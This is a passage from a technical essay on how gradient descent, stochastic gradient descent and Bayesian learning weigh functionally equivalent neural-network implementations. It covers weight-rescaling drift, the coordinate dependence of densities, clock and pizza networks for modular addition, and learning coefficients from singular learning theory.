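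*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports the same effect in larger networks, where two equivalent networks could compute very different functions after a single update. It also describes two networks that started out equivalent but differed greatly in performance when trained on handwritten digits. One was balanced, meaning that its neurons had incoming weights of roughly similar total size, and the other had been unbalanced by random rescaling.

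Other update rules avoid this problem. *Path-SGD* (2015) adjusts the step for each weight according to the other weights on the paths that run through it. In the network above, it divides the step for a by b² and the step for b by a². The update then takes (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11), which outputs 1.21x, the same as after an update from (1, 1). Each update needs about as much extra computation as processing one more training example.

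*Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) calls an update rule invariant to a transformation of the weights if training from the original weights and from the transformed weights always gives the same function. This is stricter than C in one respect, because the functions must match after every update, not just at the end. But *Path-SGD* proves this invariance only for rescaling, and some ReLU networks that compute the same function are not related by rescaling or reordering.

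### Volume and density

When weights are continuous, we measure the volume of a region instead of counting implementations. Suppose the weights a and b in the AND network can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and the network treats a weight as 1 if it is above ½ and as 0 otherwise. The settings for which the network copies x form a square with sides of ½ and an area of ¼. For the remaining settings, which have an area of ¾, the network always outputs 0.

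Let R be the region of weights that compute some behaviour, V its volume and p the density with which training returns each setting. If V is finite and not zero, the probability of the behaviour is

P(R) = ∫_R p(w) dw = V × [(1/V) ∫_R p(w) dw].

The expression in square brackets is the mean density in R, so a behaviour's probability is its volume times its mean density. For a uniform draw, the density is 1 everywhere, so "copy x" has probability ¼ × 1 and "always 0" has probability ¾ × 1. To give each behaviour a probability of ½, the density must be 2 in the small square and ⅔ elsewhere.

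If A holds, the density is constant within each region. If A does not hold, the density can vary within a region without changing the probability of the behaviour, as long as the mean stays the same. Under B, the mean density of a behaviour must change in inverse proportion to its volume, so if a change of architecture doubles the volume, the mean density must halve.

Volumes can differ because some behaviours put more conditions on the weights. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) offers this as an intuition for why randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions. In the AND network, for example, "copy x" needs both weights to be above ½, whereas "always 0" needs only one of them to be ½ or below. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), researchers drew up to ten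 billion random settings of a network and counted how often each Boolean function appeared. The most frequent functions were all simple by a measure based on data compression.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, where they also measure such volumes, use the identity to compare two regions R and S:

log [P(R)/P(S)] = log (ratio of volumes) + log (ratio of mean densities).

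They measure both volume and density relative to the distribution of the starting weights. The volume of a region is then the probability that an untrained network lies in it. The density is 1 everywhere before training, so any later difference comes from training.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a policy has one decision to make and acts with probability p. We can describe this policy by p or by its log-odds, ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. Either number identifies the policy, but which policies have equal density depends on which number we use.

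If we draw p uniformly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. The density of the same draw in terms of ℓ is p(1 − p), because a small change in ℓ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. That density is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The two policies therefore have equal density in terms of p, but in terms of ℓ the first has about 25 times the density of the second. The chance that p lies between 0.9 and 0.99 is 0.09 whether we use p or ℓ.

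Drawing ℓ uniformly is a different procedure. If ℓ is uniform between −5 and 5, p has about a 0.24 chance of lying between 0.9 and 0.99. It has only a 0.04 chance of lying between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 0.10 when p is uniform. Someone who asks for equal density has to say which procedure they mean.

The choice of coordinates can also change which policy has the highest density. Suppose p is uniform at first, and we then see the policy act three times out of three. By Bayes' rule, the density of p becomes 4p³, which is highest at p = 1. The density of the log-odds ℓ becomes 4p⁴(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, found that log-odds-type coordinates can improve on the traditional choice of probabilities.

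A density is relative to a reference measure, which assigns a volume to each region. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows that the inconsistencies disappear if we convert the measure along with the coordinates. We can label policies by ℓ and still measure the size of a region by the range of p it covers. A uniform draw of p then has density 1 everywhere again. But this does not determine which measure we should start with.

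Whether a procedure meets A can depend on what density is measured relative to. Networks often start with weights drawn from a normal distribution. If a and b are standard normal in the network that outputs a × b × x, the density per unit of area is about 2 × 10²¹ times higher at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1), although both settings output x. The distribution therefore does not meet A when density is measured per unit of area. Scherlis and Belrose measure density relative to the distribution itself, which makes it 1 everywhere, so the distribution meets A.

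No distribution over all real values of a and b can meet A by area in this network. For a given a, the values of b that put the product ab between 1 and 2 span a length of 1/|a|. Adding these lengths over all values of a gives an infinite area, and the same is true for any other range of products. A density that depended only on the product would therefore give a total probability of infinity instead of 1. Limiting the size of the weights avoids this, but the limit is then part of the choice of measure.

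Statisticians often base the measure on behaviour by using Fisher information, which reflects how quickly a model's predicted probabilities change as its parameters change. For the policy with one decision, this gives a probability of about 0.14 that p lies between 0.9 and 0.99, whether we describe the policy by p or by ℓ. But moving along a path of equivalent networks does not change the predictions, so the path has zero length. As Kristiadi and colleagues note, Fisher information does not define a valid measure of distance on the weights of networks with more parameters than they need. It therefore cannot determine what equal density means for equivalent implementations.

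Counting the settings a computer can store does not avoid the choice either. The standard 32-bit format has as many numbers between 1 and 2 as between 1,024 and 2,048, so a uniform draw from all the numbers in that format would strongly favour small weights.

Requirements B and C do not depend on a reference measure, because they concern only the total probabilities of behaviours or sets of behaviours. However, the stronger demand that all behaviours be equally likely is ambiguous when behaviours form a continuum. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) shows that the density of a function depends on how one measures the distance between functions, and in particular on how much each input counts. For example, someone who cares only about photographs could measure the distance between two image classifiers without counting how they respond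 to random noise.

### Procedures without a density

A deterministic procedure returns the same network every time. In the AND network with binary weights, it might always return (0,0). This violates A, because (0,0) then has probability 1 and the equivalent setting (0,1) has probability 0.

With continuous weights, such a procedure has no density. Any region around the network it returns has probability 1, however small the region is. Since probability is volume times mean density, the mean density must grow without limit to keep the probability at 1 as the region shrinks, and no ordinary density function does this. Jenner thought that such a procedure could still be "a perfectly fine solution", even though its density "doesn't even exist as a function". Its distribution over behaviours is still well defined, with probability 1 on the behaviour of the network it returns.

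Random starting weights do not guarantee a density either. Suppose training starts from random a and b and continues until a × b is exactly 1. The final weights lie on a curve, which has no area. A density relative to the starting distribution exists only if every region that had probability 0 before training still has probability 0 afterwards, but the curve goes from probability 0 to probability 1. Allowing a small tolerance, such as products between 0.99 and 1.01, gives a region with some area. One can also define a density along the curve, but it depends on whether one measures position by a, by b or by distance along the curve.

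## Which of several equivalent networks gradient training returns

Gradient training generally fails requirement A because it returns some networks far more often than others that compute the same function. The earlier network that multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = w2·w1·x, shows why. Its task here is to copy the input, which it does perfectly whenever w1·w2 = 1, for example when (w1, w2) is (1, 1), (2, ½) or (−1, −1). These settings all implement the same behaviour, and they form a hyperbola, a curve with two separate branches.

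### Without noise, the start determines the end

Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error of the network is (w1w2 − 1)², and the weights follow

dw1/dt = −2(w1w2 − 1)w2,  dw2/dt = −2(w1w2 − 1)w1.

Multiplying the first equation by 2w1 and the second by 2w2 gives the rates of change of w1² and w2². Both rates equal −4(w1w2 − 1)w1w2, so the difference w1² − w2² stays constant throughout training.

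The settings (1, 0) and (2, 0) are equivalent, since both always output 0. From (1, 0), the difference between the squared weights stays at 1, and gradient flow ends at about (1.27, 0.79). From (2, 0), the difference stays at 4, and gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49). Both runs produce a network that copies its input, but with different weights. The setting (0, 0) also outputs 0, but both rates of change are zero there, so training never changes the weights.

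If the starting weights are random, the end point is random too. When they are drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 93% of runs end with w1 between ½ and 2 in absolute value. Gradient flow therefore carries any unevenness in the starting distribution over to the end points.

### Noisy labels make the weights drift

In practice, training takes steps of finite size and estimates the slope from a few examples at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Suppose the labels are noisy too, so that the target for input x is x + ε, where x and ε are independent standard normal variables. Copying the input is still the best possible behaviour, but a network that copies perfectly now has an error of ε on each example, so its weights keep moving.

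The effect of one step on w1² − w2² has an exact formula, which appears in Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*. Let g be the derivative of the squared error on the current example with respect to the product w1w2, and let η be the step size. The step changes w1 to w1 − ηg·w2 and w2 to w2 − ηg·w1. If we square both and subtract, the terms in ηg cancel, which leaves

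new difference = (1 − η²g²) × old difference.

For example, the squares of the weights (2, ½) differ by 3.75. After a step of size 0.1, the weights become (1.95, 0.3) if g is 1 and (2.05, 0.7) if g is −1. In both cases, the squares then differ by 3.7125. The noise is equally likely to raise or lower the product, but it reduces the difference between the squares either way.

On the curve, g equals −2εx, and the average of g² is 4. With a step size of 0.01 and one example per step, the difference therefore halves about every 1,700 steps. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, ran SGD with these settings. Each run quickly reached the hyperbola, drifted slowly along it and settled near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started. If the labels were exact, g would be zero everywhere on the curve, and SGD would stop at the first point it reached there.

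Arditi and colleagues explain the drift by the size of the gradients. The error on an example is (x + ε − w2w1x)². On the curve, its derivatives are −2εw2x with respect to w1 and −2εw1x with respect to w2. The average of ε²x² is 1, and w2 is 1/w1, so the expected squared length of the gradient is

4(w1² + w2²) = 4(w1² + 1/w1²).

This is 8 at w1 = 1 and 17 at w1 = 2. It is smallest at w1 = 1 and w1 = −1, where the runs ended.

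The size of the gradient matters because a finite step goes in a straight line, whereas gradient flow bends as the slope changes. One can correct for most of this discrepancy by adding a term to the loss. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call the result the "entropic loss":

average loss + (η/4) × average squared gradient of a batch.

A step of SGD behaves approximately like gradient flow on the entropic loss, which adds an extra term to the average loss. With a step size of 0.01 and one example per step, this term is 0.02 at (1, 1) and 0.0425 at (2, ½). The average loss is the same at both points, so the extra term determines the direction of the drift.

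Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights, has a similar effect. The usual penalty is proportional to w1² + w2², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½). On the curve, the expected squared gradient is exactly four times this sum, so both are smallest at the same two points. But weight decay changes the behaviour slightly. With a penalty of 0.01 × (w1² + w2²), the best network outputs 0.99x instead of x.

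| Weights | Output | Expected squared gradient | w1² + w2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 8 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | x | 8 | 2 |
| (2, ½) | x | 17 | 4.25 |
| (4, ¼) | x | 64.25 | 16.06 |

The type of noise also affects which network training returns. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared three methods on essentially this network. Gradient descent without noise kept w1² − w2² constant, and SGD reduced it to zero. When they instead added equal random noise to every weight, the difference grew without limit because the weights wandered along the curve. They concluded that SGD does not reach all solutions of equal loss with equal probability. In their analysis, reducing the noise only slows the drift, so SGD and noiseless training still reach different solutions if they run for long enough.

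### Learning the identity with larger networks

In the main experiments of Arditi and colleagues, each layer of a network multiplies a list of 16 numbers by a weight matrix W, and a residual connection adds the original list to the result. The layer therefore multiplies its input by M = I + W, where I is the identity matrix. The obvious way to copy the input is to set all the weights to zero, so that each layer passes on its input unchanged. But a two-layer network also copies its input if the first layer multiplies it by any invertible matrix M1 and the second multiplies the result by the inverse of M1.

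The target was again the input plus noise, and each step used new examples. When the noise was equally strong in all directions, the theory predicted that M1 would be orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. After two million steps, the matrices in all 16 runs were close to orthogonal but not close to the identity. Weight decay brought them close to the identity.

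When the noise was stronger in some directions, the networks did stretch their inputs. Suppose that the noise in direction i has variance λ, that the average variance over all directions is 1, and that the first layer stretches this direction by a factor a. The second layer must then shrink it by the same factor. The direction's contribution to the expected squared gradient is proportional to

a² + λ/a².

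The term a² comes from the second layer, whose gradient is proportional to the input it receives from the first. The term λ/a² comes from the first layer, whose gradient includes the output noise passed back through the second. The sum a² + λ/a² is smallest when the stretch a is the fourth root of the noise variance λ, so a direction with 16 times the noise variance of another should get twice the stretch. The trained networks matched this "fourth-root law" closely.

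Weight decay did not restore the obvious solution in this case. The penalty on W is zero when every stretch factor is 1, but the noise pushes each factor towards the fourth root of λ, so the result lies between 1 and that value. If λ is 4, the factor is 1.41 without weight decay, 1.31 if the penalty's coefficient equals that of the gradient term, and 1.11 if it is ten times as large. No finite amount of weight decay brings the factor to exactly 1. The measured factors also matched these predictions.

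In networks with three to five layers, only the first and last layers reflected the unevenness of the noise. The first stretched the noisier directions by factors proportional to the fourth root of λ, and the last shrank them in the same proportion. Each layer in between stretched all directions equally.

Arditi and colleagues then changed only how the network stores its weights, replacing each matrix W with a product AB of two matrices of the same size. Since any W can be written as such a product, the network could still compute the same functions. But the gradient for A now contains B as a factor, and vice versa. If all these matrices are zero, every gradient is zero, however noisy the labels are. The expected squared gradient is therefore smallest at the obvious solution, and SGD moved towards it without any weight decay.

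Networks with and without the split started from the same M1 and M2. With equal noise in all directions, what the layers added to the residual connections at the end of training was 91% as large as the input in networks without the split, and 0.16% as large in networks with it. The contrast was the same with uneven noise and in networks with ReLU units. The final networks all came close to copying their input but were not perfectly equivalent. Their typical error was about 0.8 to 0.9% of the input's size without the split, and 0.1 to 0.2% with it.

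In these experiments, the starting point still affects which solution training reaches. A matrix that reverses orientation, as a mirror does, cannot change gradually into one that preserves it without becoming non-invertible on the way. The two kinds of solution are therefore separate, like the two branches of the hyperbola. With weight decay, a run that reached an orientation-reversing matrix ended near a mirror reflection instead of the identity.

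Arditi and colleagues note that they studied small models with a constant step size and an endless supply of new examples, and did not extend the theory to finite datasets, momentum or the adaptive optimisers used to train most large networks. They also report that the predictions became less accurate when the inputs, like the noise, were uneven and the main directions of the two did not align. Smaller steps did not close this gap, and the researchers do not yet know in general when the entropic loss predicts where SGD will end.

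### Where the noise balances

The drift in the two-weight network is an instance of a more general result. Multiplying w1 by some factor and dividing w2 by it leaves the network's function unchanged. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied a broad class of such symmetries, including the rescaling of neurons in ReLU networks. Under gradient flow, each symmetry has a conserved quantity, as in Noether's theorem. Under SGD, the noise steadily changes this quantity until the contributions from different groups of weights cancel. Ziyin and colleagues call this point a "noise equilibrium" and prove that each family of equivalent settings has exactly one, unless the noise has no effect on the conserved quantity.

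The equilibrium does not depend on which network in the family training starts from. In one experiment, SGD and gradient descent started from the same weights in a network containing a product of two matrices. SGD ended where the theory predicted, while gradient descent's solution was an order of magnitude away.

For some symmetries, the drift has no finite equilibrium. Many networks normalise the output of a layer, so doubling all the layer's weights does not change the network's output. Noise then makes the weights grow without limit unless weight decay limits their growth. The drift can also stop early if the network fits every training example perfectly, because all gradients are then zero. Ziyin and colleagues consider this irrelevant to large language models, which have far more training text than they could fit exactly.

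According to *Neural Thermodynamics*, a deep ReLU network trained without weight decay is at equilibrium when all layers have the same expected squared gradient. With weight decay and very small steps, the layers instead have the same sum of squared weights. Real training lies between these cases. In the two-weight network, both conditions give w1² = w2², but in larger networks they can differ. *Noise Balance* reports an example with 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs, in which the gradient noise became evenly balanced between the layers but the sizes of their weights became only roughly equal.

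Noise does not always lead SGD to the least sharp solution, the one where the loss rises least steeply as the weights move away. In the two-weight network, the total curvature of the loss is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, ½), so SGD does drift to the least sharp points. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a model whose solutions vary widely in sharpness, with no upper limit. In that model, SGD always ends at one particular sharpness, which depends on how unevenly the label noise is distributed across the outputs.

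Requirement A holds among reorderings of the same neurons but fails among rescalings. *Neural Thermodynamics* proves that the entropic loss removes almost every continuous symmetry of the original loss but keeps discrete ones such as swapping two neurons. If the starting weights are equally likely in any order, as they usually are, SGD returns a network and its reordered copies with the same density. The same is true of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) if the starting distribution is symmetric.

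### How the parametrisation can affect behaviour

In the two-weight network, the data determine the best function, so the drift changes only the implementation. Often, though, many different functions fit the training data equally well, and where the drift ends can then affect which function training finds.

Aladrah and colleagues describe this for a model in which each coefficient w is a product u·v. SGD drives u² − v² towards zero, so u and v end up nearly equal in size. Among these balanced settings, the volume available to a value of w is proportional to 1/|w|, so values near 0.1 have ten times as much volume as values near 1. If several values of w fit the data equally well, training tends towards coefficients near zero. The calculation assumes that w changes much faster than u² − v², so that training can explore different values of w while u² − v² stays nearly fixed.

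They also worked backwards from a desired result. To obtain coefficients of 1 or −1, they wrote each one as

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3).

At u = 0, this gives w = 1 when v = 1 and w = −1 when v = −1. Under certain conditions on the noise, SGD drives u to zero, and the volume near these two values becomes very large. They tested the formula on a physics problem whose unknown interactions were all either 1 or −1. With no penalty for other values in the loss, it did about as well as a model with an explicit, tuned penalty.

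Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found a related effect in ordinary networks. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are usually zero too, so the neuron stays inactive. Two neurons with identical weights also stay identical. Gradient noise can draw a network towards these states, which make it equivalent to a smaller network, even when this makes the training loss worse. In that case, the noise changes the network's behaviour as well as its implementation.

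### Clock and pizza networks

Equivalent settings in the examples so far differ in scale or rotation. Other differences between networks look more like the one between insertion sort and merge sort, and modular addition is the best-studied case. *The Clock and the Pizza* trained transformers to add two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59.

"Clock" networks add angles on a circle, which requires multiplying coordinates, and the attention mechanism can do this. "Pizza" networks use midpoints. All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, and ReLU neurons are enough to identify that line. The method has difficulty with points on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at or near the centre. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs. Pizza networks use several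 circles, on which the numbers are spaced differently, to compensate.

*The Clock and the Pizza* varied the strength of attention from zero, where the network weighs both inputs equally, to its normal level. Weak attention mostly led to pizzas and strong attention to clocks, with a fairly sharp transition that came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Even at full strength, one very wide network was a pizza after several attempts. Many networks were neither clocks nor pizzas. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs arranged the numbers in circles at all.

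Much of the variation comes from the architecture and the starting weights. Minibatch noise cannot explain these differences, because every training step used all the training examples. Each circle has a frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a trained network uses.

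Whether clocks and pizzas are extensionally equivalent depends on how they choose their answers. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and networks of both kinds can answer all of them correctly. If a network always gives its highest-scoring answer, two such networks have exactly the same behaviour. But their scores differ. For a circle of frequency k, the score of a candidate answer c is

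- clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)
- pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

The extra factor in the pizza's score depends on the distance between the inputs. With k = 1, it is 1 when a = b but about 0.027 when a and b are 29 apart. If the networks draw their answers at random according to these scores, a pizza will make errors at different rates for different pairs with the same sum, so it is not equivalent to a clock.

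### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds that clocks and pizzas use the same procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In both types of network, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers in a similar but less exact way, and the output layer combines the results. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. On this view, clocks and pizzas carry out the same procedure with different internal representations.

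Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that clocks do not occur in practice. They examined two networks from the original study. In the one classified as a clock, the first layer combined the inputs in the same way as the pizza, and its activity also depended on the distance between a and b. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most strongly. The distributions for the supposed clock and pizza architectures were almost the same, about 0.02 apart on a scale where 0 means identical. Both were 0.10 to 0.12 from the distribution for a simpler network without attention.

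This is good evidence that the two architectures learn similar representations, but not that the trained networks are equivalent. The study compared the activity of neurons and found a small but statistically significant difference between the two distributions. In the original study, the score of the correct answer also depended much more on the distance between the inputs in the typical pizza than in the typical clock. Whether these count as one algorithm or two matters little for requirement A, because networks that share an abstract algorithm can still use different frequencies, and training need not return them with equal probability.

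A more general method can test whether two networks work alike without first explaining either of them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two networks, their test does the following:

1. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that play no role in the task.
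2. It checks whether the internal activity of a network is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network.
3. It gives a score near 1 if each outcome is about equally common, and near 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program scored high. Those from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while sorting and counting networks scored 0.01. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so any two gave the same answer on at least 92% of the test lists, but they were not necessarily equivalent.

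They also compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". On average, pairs of Pythia models scored 0.73, pairs of GPT-2 models scored 0.92, and pairs from different families scored 0.13. This matches earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. The Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as sharing an explanation for this task, although they do not assign the same probabilities to text in general.

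## How Bayesian learning weighs implementations, and what measurements show

SGD can drift from one network to an equivalent one because its steps are noisy, but in Bayesian learning the relative weight of equivalent implementations stays the same however much data arrives. Bayesian learning multiplies each implementation's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed data, and equivalent implementations always have the same likelihood. A Bayesian learner can still return networks near one implementation far more often than networks near another, because most neighbours of an implementation are only roughly equivalent to it.

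### Solomonoff's sum over programs

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computer program. Imagine writing a program in binary by flipping a coin for each digit. A particular program of ten digits then comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and each further digit halves the probability. The probability of an output x is the sum over all the programs that produce it, which Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, writes as

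m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of program p. All programs together have a probability of at most 1, because the computer accepts only programs that mark their own end, so none is the beginning of another.

Suppose three programs produce x, one with 10 digits and two with 12. Their prior probabilities are 4/4,096, 1/4,096 and 1/4,096, for a total of 6/4,096. This prior fails requirement A because the shortest program is four times as likely as each of the others. It also fails B because a fourth program with 11 digits would raise the total to 8/4,096.

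The coding theorem implies that extra implementations can raise m(x) by at most a constant factor above what the shortest program for x contributes. If x had a million programs of 40 bits each, they would together contribute about 2⁻²⁰ to m(x), so some program for x would have only about 20 bits, plus a constant. A prior that counted only the shortest program for each output would therefore be fairly close to Solomonoff's. But the constant depends on the computer and can be large. The theorem also assumes a universal computer, one that can run any program, so it sets no such limit for a neural network of fixed size.

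Now suppose we observe the output x. Programs with other outputs drop out, and each remaining program has probability 2^(−|p|)/m(x), as Ruffini derives from Bayes' rule. The three programs above now have probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which is the same ratio of 4 to 1 to 1 as before. In general, for any two implementations p and q and any data D,

P(p | D) / P(q | D) = [P(p) / P(q)] × [P(D | p) / P(D | q)].

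If p and q are equivalent, the last fraction is 1. So if the prior gives equivalent implementations equal probability, Bayesian learning will keep their probabilities equal, however much data it receives.

The same holds for densities. In the network that outputs w2·w1·x, the weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute the same function, but a standard normal prior has about 3.1 times the density at (1, 1). Bayesian learning keeps this ratio at 3.1 whatever the data, whereas SGD with noisy labels moves from (2, ½) towards (1, 1).

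### The region around an implementation

With continuous weights, probabilities belong to regions. After n examples, the probability of a region is proportional to

∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density and L_n(w) is the average loss on the examples, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to each correct answer. Two equivalent settings have the same loss. But one may have many neighbours that behave almost identically, while the other's neighbours quickly go wrong.

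Suppose a network outputs a × b² × x, using the weight b twice, and the correct output is always 0. The settings (a, b) = (0, 1) and (a, b) = (1, 0) both achieve this. If x² averages 1, the mean squared error is a²b⁴. This is about a² near (0, 1) and about b⁴ near (1, 0), and b⁴ rises much more slowly than a² as the weights move away from these settings.

| Largest error allowed | Range of a near (0, 1) | Range of b near (1, 0) | Ratio |
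|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 10 |
| 1/100,000,000 | −0.0001 to 0.0001 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 100 |

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast this volume shrinks as the limit on extra loss tightens. If c is the largest extra loss allowed, the volume of nearby weights within that limit is roughly proportional to c^λ when c is small. A lower coefficient means more volume remains as c shrinks. In the example, λ is ½ at (0, 1) and ¼ at (1, 0). For a network with N weights, λ is N/2 if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and can be lower if the loss is flatter in some of them.

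Bayesian learning tightens the limit as data accumulate. After n examples, a network whose average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n has lost most of its probability. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, the study of such models, derived a formula for the result. The free energy F_n of a region is the negative logarithm of the integral above, and around a best setting w* it is

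F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n + smaller terms.

A region with lower free energy is more probable. The first term is the same for two equivalent settings, so the region around the setting with the lower coefficient is more probable by a factor of about n raised to the difference between the coefficients. If the difference is ½, the factor is about 100 with 10,000 examples and about 1,000 with a million. These figures leave out constant factors and the smaller terms, which Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, expect to play a significant role when the learner is inferring a program.

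Equivalent points can have equal density even when the regions around them have different probabilities. In the example with a and b, a uniform prior meets requirement A before and after learning, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) always have the same density. Yet after 10,000 examples, the learner is about ten times as likely to return a network close to (1, 0) as one close to (0, 1).

Under the formula, a faulty network can also be more probable than a correct one for a time. Suppose its average loss is 0.001 higher than the correct network's, but its coefficient is lower by 2. After 1,000 examples, the extra loss adds 1 to its free energy, and the lower coefficient subtracts about 14. The correct network becomes more probable only after about 20,000 examples. Here, the volume around an implementation affects which behaviour the learner returns.

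Unlike density, the coefficient does not change under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, because this only multiplies small volumes by a roughly constant factor. But it depends on how the network's weights encode its behaviour. If an ordinary weight B replaces b², the network outputs a × B × x and can still compute the same functions. The mean squared error is then a²B², and the coefficient is ½ near both (0, 1) and (1, 0).

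### Programs that tolerate errors

Murfet and Troiani apply this theory to Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. Their programs are discrete, so Murfet and Troiani first place them in a continuous space by giving each entry in the table a probability for each possible value. The machine that runs the program draws a fresh value every time it uses an entry. An ordinary program is the special case in which every entry has one value with probability 1.

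An "error syndrome" is a record of which uses of which entries went wrong during a run. Murfet and Troiani determine the shape of the loss around a program by counting the syndromes that change its output. Single errors are enough to determine the curvature. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways one error of type i can change the program's answer to the input x. The curvature for two types of error, i and j, depends on the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over all inputs. If an error of some type can never change an answer by itself, the loss has no curvature in the corresponding direction.

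This leads to a link between error correction and the learning coefficient. Suppose a program still gives the right answer whenever at most C errors occur, and let every error have a small probability of up to ε. A wrong answer needs at least C + 1 errors, so its probability is at most of the order of ε^(C+1). The loss grows roughly as the square of this probability. If the extra loss may be at most c, then ε can be about as large as c^(1/(2(C+1))). With d possible types of error, the volume within the limit is at least of the order of c^(d/(2(C+1))), and so

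λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

A program that corrects any single error has a coefficient of at most d/4, compared with the general limit of d/2. It can therefore have much more probability around it than an equivalent program without error correction.

Murfet and Troiani prove the bound only for noise confined to a chosen set of errors, because no program can tolerate every single error. If the machine enters the wrong state at its last step, it has no later step in which to correct the error. Adding error-correction instructions may also change the learning coefficient in other ways, so the bound does not establish that the coefficient will fall overall.

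Their main example is detectA, a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It has six instructions, each of which specifies a symbol to write, a state to enter and a direction to move. There are 30 possible errors in these entries. Murfet and Troiani ran the machine for two steps on the strings A, B, AA, AB, BA and BB, and found that 24 of the errors never change an answer when they occur alone. If only these 24 can occur, the coefficient is at most 6 instead of 12. Some pairs of these errors do change an answer. For instance, the machine wrongly rejects the string A if it writes a B over the A and then misreads the instruction that applies when it reads a B after accepting.

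Of the six remaining errors, three affect only the string BA. Their effects are proportional to each other, so together they add only one direction of curvature. The loss therefore curves in only 4 of the 30 directions. Two of the flat directions would require a negative error probability, so no noisy program lies along them.

Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function. The network with output a × b² × x shows that this is possible. Their own comparison of two equivalent programs is less informative. They compared detectA with a second version, found by random search in earlier work, for a single type of error. Both versions had the same curvature and a coefficient of ½ in that direction, but the comparison does not cover the other 29 directions.

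The results also depend on the machine that runs the programs. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine with a built-in table of answers that lets it skip part of a program. Errors in the skipped part would have no effect, so the shape of the loss would no longer reflect how that part works. The choice of machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable result for the geometry around a program, and they think it unreasonable to expect each program to have a single correct geometry.

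### Do networks learn behaviours in proportion to volume?

A Bayesian learner whose prior is the distribution of a network's random starting weights returns each behaviour that fits the training data with probability proportional to its volume under that distribution. According to the volume hypothesis, ordinary training does roughly the same. The probability of a behaviour is its volume times its mean density, so if the hypothesis is true, training leaves the mean density about equal for all behaviours that fit the data. Training would then fail requirement B, because extra implementations would add volume to a behaviour and make it more likely.

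In theory, SGD could sample weights in this way. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would resemble a standard Bayesian sampling method if its noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. At the right noise level, it would then reach each minimum of the loss with a probability proportional to the total Bayesian weight around it. But real gradient noise varies with the weights, which is why SGD drifts among equivalent networks. Researchers have therefore tested the hypothesis experimentally.

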